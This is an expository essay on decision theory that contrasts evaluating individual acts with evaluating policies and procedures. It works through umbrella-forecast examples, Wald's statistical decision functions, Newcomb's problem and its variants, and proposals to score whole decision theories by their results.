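# Best policy or best act: how to evaluate decision procedures, and what optimality means as a target

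## Acts, policies and decision procedures

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given preferences and limited information should choose. Theorists usually rank the options that a person, firm or machine faces in a single choice, but they can also rank the rules that produce the choices. A chess player, for example, may want to know which move to make now, or which way of picking moves wins the most games. In most everyday problems the two rankings agree, because an agent who makes the best choice every time is following the best rule. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued over problems where the rankings disagree since at least 1969. That year Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which someone decides what to put in a box based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

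Anyone building a good decision-maker will have to settle for approximations, and it seems reasonable to want to know what they approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that people who cannot write down, even in principle, what makes a decision the best one are probably not ready to devise shortcuts for finding it. They are writing about artificial agents, though the point would also apply to a trading desk or a central bank. What a designer would have to write down depends on whether "best" applies to single choices or to the rules behind them.

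### Utilities, acts and policies

A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. It need not measure money or pleasure. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When harms are easier to count than benefits, statisticians use loss, which is utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

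An act is a single choice made at one moment on the information then available, such as picking up an umbrella this morning. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it". A decision procedure is the method or program the agent uses to choose its acts. Two different procedures can produce the same policy. For example, one walker might compute the chance of rain each morning while another follows a note taped to the door, and both carry umbrellas on exactly the same days. They still differ in how much effort they spend, and a neighbour could predict the second walker's choices by reading the note.

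The in-the-moment value of an act is its expected utility, computed with the probabilities held at the time of choice, after the observation. The ex ante value of a policy or procedure is its expected utility, computed with the probabilities held before any observation.

The phrase "the probability of an outcome if the agent acts" needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who concludes that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He has forgotten that studying raises the probability of passing. The probabilities must therefore depend on the act, and there are two main accounts of how.

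Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. With *a* for the act, *s* for the possible states of the world and *u* for utility, the value of an act is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

and the agent should choose the act for which V is highest. In effect an agent who follows EDT asks how good the news would be that it had performed the act. The trouble, for critics, is that an act can be evidence for a state without doing anything to bring it about. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, yet the first toss has no influence on the second.

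Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only influence. David Lewis's version of 1981 runs

U(a) = Σₖ P(k) · u(a, k)

where each *k* is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. The weights P(k) stay the same whichever act the agent considers, and all the dependence sits inside the hypotheses. Other versions exist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

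Both formulas are usually used to score acts. After an observation *o*, the agent conditions each probability on *o* and applies the formula again. Whether to use EDT or CDT is a separate question from whether to evaluate acts or policies, because someone could substitute a whole policy for *a*, evaluate its adoption, and still have to choose between the two formulas.

### An umbrella and a forecast

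Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. Carrying an umbrella keeps a walker dry but lowers their utility by 1. Getting wet lowers it by 4.

Out of a hundred days, then, 30 are wet and 70 are dry. The forecaster announces rain on 24 of the wet days and 14 of the dry ones, so the walker hears "rain" on 38 days, and it rains on 24 of them. The walker hears "dry" on the other 62 days, and it rains on 6 of them.

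We can evaluate the acts one at a time by comparing their expected losses after each forecast. After "rain", the probability of rain is 24/38, or about 0.63, so leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 4 × 0.63, or about 2.53, compared with 1 for taking it. After "dry", the probability of rain is 6/62, or just under 0.10, so leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of about 0.39, compared with 1 for taking it. The best act is therefore to take the umbrella after "rain" and leave it after "dry". EDT and CDT agree on this because carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain and, once the walker knows the forecast, gives no further evidence of it.

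With two possible forecasts and two acts, there are four policies. A policy's expected loss is the sum of two terms, one for days when the forecast is "rain" and one for days when it is "dry". Each term is the probability of that forecast times the expected loss of the policy's act given that forecast.

| Policy | Contribution after "rain" | Contribution after "dry" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
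| Follow the forecast | 0.38 (take) | 0.24 (leave) | 0.62 |
| Always take it | 0.38 (take) | 0.62 (take) | 1.00 |
| Never take it | 0.96 (leave) | 0.24 (leave) | 1.20 |
| Defy the forecast | 0.96 (leave) | 0.62 (take) | 1.58 |

Following the forecast is the best policy, and the walker would have arrived at it by choosing the best act after each forecast, without comparing policies.

### Why the two scores agree

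Write π for a policy, π(o) for the act it prescribes after observation *o*, and v(a, o) for the in-the-moment value of act *a* after *o*. The ex ante value of the policy is

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) · v(π(o), o)

that is, the sum over observations of their probability times the expected payoff that follows. The policy does not appear in P(o). And the term for any one observation contains the policy only through the act prescribed there, so a change in what the walker does after "rain" leaves the "dry" term alone. The whole sum is then largest when each term is largest, and since multiplying by a fixed positive number never changes which act comes out on top, each term is largest when the act has the highest in-the-moment value.

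Conversely, a policy with the highest ex ante value must prescribe the best act after every observation that has positive probability. If it prescribes a worse act after some such observation o, replacing only that act with the best one raises the policy's ex ante value by P(o) times the difference between the two acts' expected values given o. In the umbrella case, switching from leaving the umbrella to taking it after a forecast of "rain" saves 0.38 × 1.53, or 0.58. This is the difference in value between never taking the umbrella and following the forecast. It is also the difference between defying the forecast and always taking the umbrella, as expected if each forecast contributes a separate term to the policy's value.

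The "positive probability" condition matters because if the forecaster never announces snow, a policy can prescribe anything after "snow" without losing ex ante value, even an act that would be foolish if snow were announced. This is a technicality in the umbrella case, but it becomes more important when the agent's own policy helps determine which observations occur.

Separability reduces the number of comparisons needed. If the forecaster used ten grades of likelihood instead of two, there would be 1,024 policies to compare, but the walker would need only ten comparisons between taking and leaving, one for each grade.

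The result carries over to problems with several decisions in a row. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, discuss a walker in the Lake District who first decides whether to buy a newspaper for its forecast, at a cost of one unit of utility, and then whether to bring a waterproof. The walker can fix the whole plan in advance, which game theorists call solving the problem in normal form, or make each choice on reaching it, which they call extensive form. For an agent who maximises expected utility, both methods give the same answer, and one can find it by backward induction: start with the last choices, replace each with the value of its best option, and work back to the beginning. Huntley and Troffaes explicitly assume that the agent's decisions do not bear on the state of the world, and their paper does not cover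 cases where they do, which is where most of the trouble arises.

The agreement of the two scores uses these assumptions:

- The policy does not affect the probabilities of the observations, or of the states of the world behind them.
- The payoff after an observation depends only on the act chosen there, and on nothing that the policy prescribes for other observations.
- The agent meets each decision point once and recognises it. A walker who may already have stood at the door this morning, and cannot remember, has no separate term to maximise for each visit.
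- Nobody reacts to the agent's way of deciding.
- Deciding is free.

Each of the following cases breaks at least one of these assumptions. The assumption that nobody reacts is not strictly independent of the others, because a reaction causes problems by changing a probability or a payoff. It is listed separately because reactions are the most common cause of such changes.

A small change to the umbrella case shows how. Suppose the walker owns no umbrella and buys a disposable one each time from a seller at the gate, who would accept 1. After "rain", going without an umbrella has an expected loss of 2.53, so a walker who takes the best act at each moment will pay any price below that. A seller who knows this charges 2.50. Each purchase is still the best act available at the time, but the policy's expected loss rises to 0.38 × 2.50 + 0.24, or 1.19. If the seller knows that the walker refuses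 to pay more than 1, the seller charges 1 and the expected loss is only 0.62. The walker's policy therefore affects the price the walker observes. Soares and Fallenstein stress that such situations can arise whenever others can predict the agent even partially.

A procedure's loss includes the effort of deciding, which its policy's loss leaves out. Suppose that looking up the forecast and thinking about it adds 0.5 to the walker's loss each morning. The policy of following the forecast still has an expected loss of 0.62, but the procedure that carries it out has an expected loss of 1.12, which is worse than the loss of 1 from grabbing the umbrella without thinking. Research on bounded optimality, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run, starts from such gaps between policy and procedure.

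### Wald and the scoring of whole rules

Statisticians judged whole rules long before anyone worried about predictors. O'Reilly's *Decision functions* quotes an 1887 passage in which the economist Francis Edgeworth credited Gauss and Laplace with the idea that the value to assign to a measured quantity depends on how often and how seriously a method errs in the long run.

Abraham Wald set out a general version in a 1939 paper. His book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) extended the theory to experiments that proceed in stages. Wald's decision function specifies, for every possible sample, whether the experimenter should continue observing (and what to observe) or stop, and which decision to take on stopping. In one of his examples, a buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods with an unknown proportion of defective units. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the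 buyer decides from a sample.

Wald scored such a rule by its risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of the observations, computed separately for each possible state of the world. He thought it reasonable to judge a rule "entirely" by this function. The score is ex ante because it averages over all the samples that might have come up, without giving extra weight to the one that did.

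His comparison of two simple rules shows why this is useful. An experimenter takes nine observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, and must decide whether the mean is below zero. One rule uses the sign of the average, and the other uses the sign of the median. The rules agree on many samples, but the one that uses the average has a lower risk for every value of the mean at which an error carries a loss, and an equal risk elsewhere, so Wald calls it uniformly better. No single sample could show this without a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the states held before the data arrive. Without a prior, the experimenter also has no probabilities for the states after seeing the sample, so the possible decisions have no expected utility at that point, though each rule still has a risk for every value of the mean.

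With a prior, both scores exist and the umbrella argument applies again. Wald called a rule a Bayes solution if it minimises the risk averaged over the prior. In an example with two hypotheses and an equal loss for either mistake, he found the Bayes solution by computing the probability of each hypothesis given the sample and accepting the more probable one. Choosing the best act for each sample thus minimised the ex ante average.

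An earlier theorem strongly supports the harmony between the two scores. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) proves, under weak conditions, that for any rule that is not a Bayes solution for some prior, there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher in any state. So even a statistician who refuses to adopt a prior, and looks only at how rules perform, loses nothing by keeping to rules that some prior would justify act by act. However, the theorem assumes a setting where, as Wald put it, Nature picks the true distribution and the experimenter picks the rule, each in ignorance of the other's choice. This setting excludes cases where the distribution is chosen in response to the rule.

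Evaluation across samples is still the core of the theory. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, an economist's restatement, Manski (2022) computes a rule's expected welfare in each state and then lists three ways to choose a rule from those numbers. The first is to maximise their average under a prior, and the second is to maximise the lowest of them (maximin, or minimax if one counts losses). The third is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from what the best act for that state would have achieved. The derivation above covers only the average.

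Minimax can make the two scores diverge even in ordinary statistical problems without a predictor. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give a small example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. An agent must predict whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1, and loses 1 for a wrong prediction. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another quantity X, also 0 or 1, but it knows nothing about how X and Y are related. Its uncertainty is therefore represented by a set of probability distributions, and it guards against the worst of them.

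Before observing X, the agent's best policy is to ignore it and always predict 1, which has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. Once the agent sees X = 0, every probability for Y is possible, because Y could always be 0 when X is 0, or always 1. The minimax choice is then to toss a fair coin between the two predictions, for an expected loss of 1/2. The same is true if it sees X = 1. The agent therefore knows in advance that it will abandon its policy whatever it sees, and that the replacement is worse by the standard it holds before observing X.

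The derivation fails because the worst case is no longer a sum of separate terms. After X = 0, the agent's worst case is a distribution in which Y is always 0 when X = 0. After X = 1, it is a distribution in which Y is always 0 when X = 1. No single distribution in the set does both, since Y would then never be 1. The agent therefore considers one worst case when it evaluates a whole policy in advance, but a different one for each observation when it evaluates them separately.

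The same thing happens in the umbrella case if carrying the umbrella means a loss of 1.3 instead of 1, and the walker knows that it rains on 30% of days but doesn't know how good the forecaster is. Before the forecast, the best policy is never to carry the umbrella, which has an expected loss of 1.2. After any forecast, the walker can't rule out that rain is certain, so a walker who fears a loss of 4 carries the umbrella and accepts the loss of 1.3.

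Grünwald and Halpern doubt that this is real inconsistency. They model the problem as a game against a bookmaker who picks the distribution, and show that the two verdicts are solutions to different games. If the bookmaker must choose before X appears, the advance policy is right, and it stays right after the observation. If the bookmaker chooses afterwards, the coin toss is right all along. The verdicts coincide when the set of distributions is "rectangular", which means that it contains every combination of its probabilities for X with its conditional probabilities for Y, chosen separately for each value of X. Then whatever is minimax after every observation is also minimax in advance. The converse also requires every distribution in the set to give every observation positive probability. There is no conflict when the set contains only one distribution, as in the umbrella case with its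 original numbers.

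## Newcomb's problem: scoring the choice or the chooser

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The day before, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

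| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick presented it as a clash between two standard principles. One is to maximise expected utility. The other, dominance, is to choose an option that does better than its rivals in every state of the world, if there is one.

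Let utility be dollars. An agent who follows EDT uses the probability of each forecast given each act:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So this agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing has the higher value when 1,000,000r > 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, that is, when r > 0.5005.

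For an agent who follows CDT, the opaque box is already full or already empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. The agent's probability that the box is full, q, is therefore the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal facts clearer. A psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he thought you would refuse the bill, so refusing it now cannot affect whether the million is there.

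The agent sees nothing before choosing, so there are only two policies, and they look the same as the two acts. But someone who evaluates the act takes the contents of the box as fixed, while someone who evaluates the policy starts before the forecast, when how the agent will choose can still affect what the predictor puts in the box. The umbrella argument, by contrast, assumed that the walker's policy had no effect on the weather.

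### When the agent can see into both boxes

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a variant in which the agent learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Agents who follow CDT still take both boxes, for the same reason as before. Agents who follow EDT now do too, because they can already see the contents and their choice gives them no further evidence about them. If they see the million, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,001,000. If they see an empty box, the values are 0 and 1,000. Since the predictor is usually right, most of these agents see an empty box.

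There are now two possible observations and therefore four policies. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, fills the box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000, and is right 99% of the time. The ex ante values are then:

| Policy | Chance that the box is full | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| One box whatever the agent sees | 0.99 | $990,000 |
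| Both boxes whatever the agent sees | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | 0.01 | $10,010 |

In the umbrella case, replacing an act with a better one always raised the policy's value. Here, an agent with the best policy who switches to the better act after seeing a full box gains $1,000 at that moment but lowers the policy's value by $979,010. The probability of the observation now depends on the policy, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. After an empty box, taking the $1,000 is the better act and also raises the policy's value, though only by $10.

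Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls these "open" Newcomb problems and argues that they are a problem for everyone, because EDT and CDT both recommend whatever is best at the time of decision. Some people are willing to leave the money anyway. When Wolfgang Schwarz taught the original problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their argument also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

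An agent who follows EDT can foresee this trouble. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers a version in which the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to decide without looking. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes, which is evidence that the predictor left the opaque box empty. Wells calculates that the agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid the free look if the predictor is 90% accurate, and up to $979,000 if it is 99% accurate.

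### Why ain'cha rich?

Wells imagines two people, Eva and Casey, who play the original game once a month for years but forget each round and always believe they are playing only once. Eva follows EDT and averages $990,000 a month, while Casey follows CDT and averages $11,000. Defenders of one-boxing taunt Casey with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One version of the argument for one-boxing holds that the rational option is the one with the highest expected return, and that one-boxing has it. Wells points out that the expected return here is the value that EDT assigns, so the argument assumes EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are reliably richer, and the simplest explanation would be that they choose well and two-boxers choose badly.

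Gibbard and Harper gave the standard causal reply, and Lewis and Joyce endorsed it. Before anyone chose, the predictor set aside the million dollars for people it expected to choose irrationally, so the irrational choice is, in Lewis's phrase, "richly pre-rewarded". Casey almost never has a million dollars in front of him, but he makes the most of what he does have, while Eva leaves $1,000 behind every month. Wells illustrates the reply with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players happen to take one box and green-eyed players both, the one-boxers will be far richer. Nobody would conclude that leaving the $1,000 is rational, because eye color explains the gap.

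Joyce adds a conversation between Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says yes, because she would be better off if she were the refusing type. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and she can still think that Irene wasted $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this answer in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He argues that Irene's "type" is only her readiness to refuse the money, so Rachel is envying a choice she could make herself, rather than a trait like eye colour that is separate from anything a person does.

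Both sides are using the same arithmetic. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, stages the debate as a dialogue about which long-run averages one may fairly compare. With the numbers used here, the averages are:

| | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full in 99% of rounds | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Opaque box full in 1% of rounds | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxer in the dialogue compares $990,000 with $11,000, because people who take one box should expect to be in the top row and people who take both should expect to be in the bottom row. The two-boxer compares averages within a row. She argues that the predictor could have made every forecast before the first round, so nobody's choice determines their row. On her view, the sign of rationality is the wealth a choice creates, whichever row the chooser is in.

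Gallow's two-boxer also has a good counterexample. In an earlier round, everyone faced two transparent cups. The right cup held $10, and the left held $100 only if the predictor had expected the player to leave the right cup. A contestant named Fred saw $100, took it and left the $10. The one-boxer had seen an empty left cup. She agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 too, even though he came out richer than she did. She explains that Fred faced a different choice from hers. That seems right, but it means that defenders of EDT also need a rule about which comparisons are fair.

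Adam Bales, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who reject the argument, thinks the debate stalls over what makes a comparison between agents fair. A natural rule is that we may compare two agents only if their circumstances are alike in everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. This explains why the eye-colour comparison is unfair, but applying the rule to Newcomb's problem requires saying what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", the contents of the box have to be the same for both agents, and two-boxers come out ahead. If it means "give evidence of", the contents may vary with the choice, and one-boxers come out ahead. Each side wins under its own reading, but EDT and CDT disagree about which reading is right.

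### A game that EDT loses

Wells agrees with the causal reply but thinks causal theorists can also argue against EDT. He looks for a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and agents who follow EDT still end up poorer.

A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill that the agent must pay. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay the $3,000, and it sets a light based on that forecast and the box's contents. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay the $3,000, the light is off. In every other case, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light for free before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

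Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, an agent who follows EDT reasons that paying would show that the predictor expected it to pay, which is possible only if the box holds the cheque. Paying is therefore worth a certain $3,000. Taking the box for nothing leaves a one-third chance of the bill, so it is worth (2/3) × 6,000 − (1/3) × 4,000, or about $2,667, and the agent pays. If the light is off, the agent also pays, because taking the box for nothing means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying gives a one-third chance of the cheque and an expected loss of about $3,667.

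Before looking, the same agent hopes that it won't pay, because each act then leaves an even chance of the cheque. Paying has an expected loss of $2,000, while taking the box for nothing has an expected gain of $1,000. The agent therefore hands over the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for nothing, and loses $1,000 on average. Agents who follow CDT look at the light, take the box for nothing, and gain $1,000 on average. The coin gives both groups the cheque equally often, so the contents of the box don't explain the difference.

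A defender of EDT might say that the loss comes from being unable to commit to a plan. Wells replies that agents who follow CDT can't commit either, and they do fine. He has a point, but the case counts against using EDT to choose each act after looking at the light. If the agent can bind itself to a plan in advance, EDT selects the plan of looking at the light for free and taking the box without paying. EDT's choice of plan differs from its choice of act for the same reason as with transparent boxes, because what the agent will do is evidence about what it will see. The light is on 75% of the time for agents who take the box without paying and 25% of the time for agents who pay.

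### Varying the act or varying the theory

Greene thinks the two sides are running different experiments. A pharmacist finds out what a drug does by varying only the treatment and controlling for other factors. Decision theorists can do something similar in thought, but they have to decide what to vary.

Theorists might vary the act while holding fixed everything it doesn't cause, including what is in the opaque box. Anyone who takes the $1,000 then ends up $1,000 richer than if they had left it, whether or not they can see into the boxes. Theorists might instead vary the act without controlling for the forecast, which measures a correlation. This favours one-boxing in the original problem and two-boxing when the agent can see the money. But a theorist studying the effects of decision theories should vary the theory, by giving some agents a one-boxing theory and others a two-boxing theory,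 letting the predictor examine them, and comparing their winnings. The agents with the one-boxing theory do better in both versions. On this diagnosis, someone can accept a fully causal account of expected utility and still favour one-boxing, because adopting the one-boxing theory causes the predictor to fill the box.

David Gauthier had earlier said something similar about dispositions to choose. Greene adds a method, which he needs because decision theorists normally judge a choice by what the agent believed, while an experiment takes place in a world that may differ from those beliefs. In the original problem, Nozick says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. We can't infer an average payout from that, since the predictor might be a fraud.

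In Greene's method, the theorist first describes the agent's point of view in as much detail as the decision requires, including the agent's probabilities and causal beliefs. The theorist then imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and the agent's degrees of belief match the objective chances. For example, an agent who is 99% confident in the predictor faces one that is right 99% of the time. Finally, the theorist works out the average results of different acts, or of different theories, in that situation. An agent who gives up $1,000 because of a fraud has a false belief, and Greene doesn't count the loss against the agent's decision theory. He says doing so would be like blaming a flu treatment for failing people who only think they have the flu.

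Such a situation may be impossible to construct for some decision problems. Greene says this shouldn't affect how we judge the others. Someone who uses a special rule, such as minimising the largest regret, when no probabilities are available has no reason to insist on that rule when probabilities are available.

The method must also handle a case where one-boxing reasoning looks silly. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. If she treats smoking simply as evidence, she should give it up, since smokers get cancer more often. In Greene's version, a process unrelated to Susan's choices gives some percentage of people the lesion. Neither her act nor her decision theory changes that percentage, so quitting would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from cancer, and she should smoke. This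 result helps Greene because it shows that evaluating theories by their success isn't equivalent to EDT.

Greene's one-boxing verdict depends on timing. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory could not have caused it. Greene accepts this and says that an experiment on such a case would be studying whatever produced the agent. Timing also makes trouble for Christopher Meacham's proposal that agents follow the plan they would have chosen with the probabilities they held before they had any evidence. An agent that evaluates plans causally would have to estimate, without any evidence, how likely it is that the forecast is still to come. Greene calculates that with a near-perfect predictor, the one-boxing plan wins only if this probability is at least about 0.001, and he doubts that anyone could say what it is. He also suspects that no theory does best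 in every fair problem.

### The expected utility of imposing a theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the idea of varying the theory a precise form. He imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow a decision theory, perhaps through education, and wants to know which one to promote. Let D be the theory that an agent follows, A its act and U its utility. A(d) and U(d) are the act and the utility that would result if the policymaker set D to d. A theory's score is then

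E(U(d))

the average utility in the population if everyone followed d. In Sjölander's model an agent is one particular setting of all the background factors that the equations leave unexplained, such as parental genes, and the average runs over those settings.

He scores EDT and CDT alongside his own proposal, personal decision theory (PDT). Under EDT and CDT, as he defines them, agents should maximise an average over the population they belong to. Under PDT, each agent should maximise the utility it would get itself.

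His theorems assume that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their own theory tells them to maximise, and that a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. The second assumption means that U(a, d), the utility that would result from setting the act to a and the theory to d, equals U(a) for every a and d. A theory would violate this assumption if thinking about it made people miserable.

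- Theorem 1: with correct beliefs, EDT leads every agent to the same act, and so does CDT.
- Theorem 2: with both assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as any theory that leads everyone to the same act.
- Theorem 3: with both assumptions, PDT scores at least as high as any theory.

Theorem 1 holds because all the agents are maximising the same population average. For Theorem 2, if a theory matters only through the act it picks, then imposing the theory has the same result as imposing the act. CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did a, so no other single act can score higher. Together, the two theorems imply that CDT scores at least as high as EDT.

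PDT can improve on this by letting people do different things. Suppose 60% of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the other 40% the reverse. Everyone smokes under CDT, for an average utility of 0.6, while under PDT each person does what suits them and the average is 1. This is less impressive than it sounds, because "correct beliefs" in PDT means that each agent knows exactly what utility each act would bring them, which few smokers know.

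In Newcomb's problem, let x be the $1,000 and z the $1,000,000. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects two-boxing and 0 if it expects one-boxing. Then

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

Sjölander allows the predictor to pick up signs of the agent's decision theory, for example in eye movements or neural activity. The theory can therefore affect the payout through the forecast, and not only through the act. An agent made to follow CDT and an agent made to follow EDT could take the same boxes and still have different expected payouts. This violates the second assumption, so Theorems 2 and 3 no longer apply.

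The scores have to come from the payoff formula instead. Taking averages gives

E(U(d)) = x · P(A(d) = 1) + z · (1 − P(Y(d) = 1))

Agents who follow CDT or PDT take both boxes, so for them the first term is x. Agents who follow EDT take one box if the predictor is accurate enough, so for them it is zero. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT rather than EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing:

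Δ = P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1)

Subtracting EDT's score from CDT's leaves x − zΔ. CDT therefore wins only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 here.

If the predictor remains 99% accurate after the policymaker steps in, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and EDT yields $979,000 more per person than CDT. If imposing CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by 0.0005, CDT yields $500 more. If Δ is zero, CDT yields $1,000 more.

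The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. A predictor might be 99% accurate because it uses people's age and education, which happen to correlate with the decision theories they hold. If the policymaker then changed everyone's theory, the forecasts would not change, so Δ would be zero. An agent who follows EDT would still take one box, because EDT uses the correlation between acts and forecasts, which is 0.98 in the current population. The standard description of the problem gives the predictor's accuracy but not Δ, so two people can accept every number in it and still disagree about which theory does better.

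Sjölander also considers theories that require agents to randomise. Suppose the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing were the square of the agent's own chance of taking both boxes. Under the best theory, agents would then take both boxes once in 2,000 times and earn an average of 25 cents more than if they always took one box.

### What makes a test fair

Any decision theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. Greene mentions a demon that kills everyone who follows CDT, and compares it to a drug trial in which somebody poisons the patients who receive the drug. He proposes that the rewards in a fair problem must not depend essentially on which theory the agent holds. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning, so Greene thinks it is false that the predictor rewards people for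 being irrational. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. Newcomb's predictor bases its rewards only on the choice it expects, whereas a being would be rewarding a way of thinking if it paid people for listing their options in English and picking the last in alphabetical order, but paid nothing to those who made the same choice for another reason.

Sjölander needs a similar condition to extend his comparison beyond EDT and CDT. He assumes that if two theories have everyone take the same boxes, the predictor is equally likely to expect two-boxing under either. He acknowledges that this could fail because agents who follow CDT might be harder to predict than agents who follow PDT, even though they all take both boxes. The predictor would then be rewarding agents to some extent for the theory they follow, even if nobody intended it to.

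Wells has a stricter requirement, that the agents have the same opportunities whatever they choose. His coin-toss game meets it, but Newcomb's problem does not. The two standards seem to suit different questions. If we want to know whether an act was good, the contents of the box are part of the agent's situation, so comparing agents who faced different contents is misleading. If we want to know how good a theory is, the contents may be one of its effects. Holding them fixed would then be like testing a blood-pressure drug by comparing only patients who end up with the same blood pressure.

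How well the eye-colour analogy holds also depends on Δ. Wells imagines that the predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for those with a certain neural property. If the property is as fixed as eye colour, nobody can get the million by changing their theory, so Δ is zero and the analogy holds. If the property is part of holding a one-boxing theory, people who change their theory change what the scan shows. The scan could be 99% accurate in either case, so its accuracy doesn't determine Δ.

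### Choosing a theory and choosing a box

A causal theorist can accept Sjölander's score without giving up two-boxing. The score is itself causal, since it measures what would happen if a policymaker intervened. Imposing a theory on people is an act, so a policymaker who follows CDT would judge it by its effects. If the forecasts are still to come and the predictor will notice the change, this policymaker would impose EDT. If the forecasts have already been made, Δ is zero and the policymaker would impose CDT. Neither choice contradicts the claim that a person facing the boxes should take both.

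The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a defender of CDT can approve of cultivating a disposition to take one box, and even hold that a fully rational agent would have done so beforehand, while maintaining that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. The defender evaluates an act in given circumstances separately from how the agent got into them. Rachel's answer to Irene relies on the same distinction.

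This is consistent, but it gives a well-informed follower of CDT who expects to meet the predictor a reason to stop following CDT. Yudkowsky concludes that an artificial agent built to take both boxes, but able to change its own code, would rewrite itself to take one if it considered the problem in advance. Greene thinks it odd to count an agent's rationality among the obstacles to its goals, along with false beliefs and bad luck. A causal theorist can reply that CDT was only ever a standard for acts, and I see no inconsistency in that reply. But CDT's verdicts about boxes then offer little guidance to the designer of a decision-maker, because the designer is choosing which theory it will follow.

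The score also doesn't support EDT in general. If the boxes are transparent, agents who follow EDT take both, as do agents who follow CDT, and both theories score $11,000 if the predictor is still 99% accurate. To reach $990,010, the policymaker would have to impose a theory under which people who see both the million dollars and the thousand take only the million.

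## The blackmailed trading program: deciding before or after the threat

With transparent boxes, the best policy requires an agent to turn down $1,000 it can see, which can look absurd. Refusing to pay a blackmailer looks more reasonable, though it can involve the same conflict between the best policy and the best act. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats, suggests that many people have a strong intuition against giving in because doing so encourages others to extort them too.

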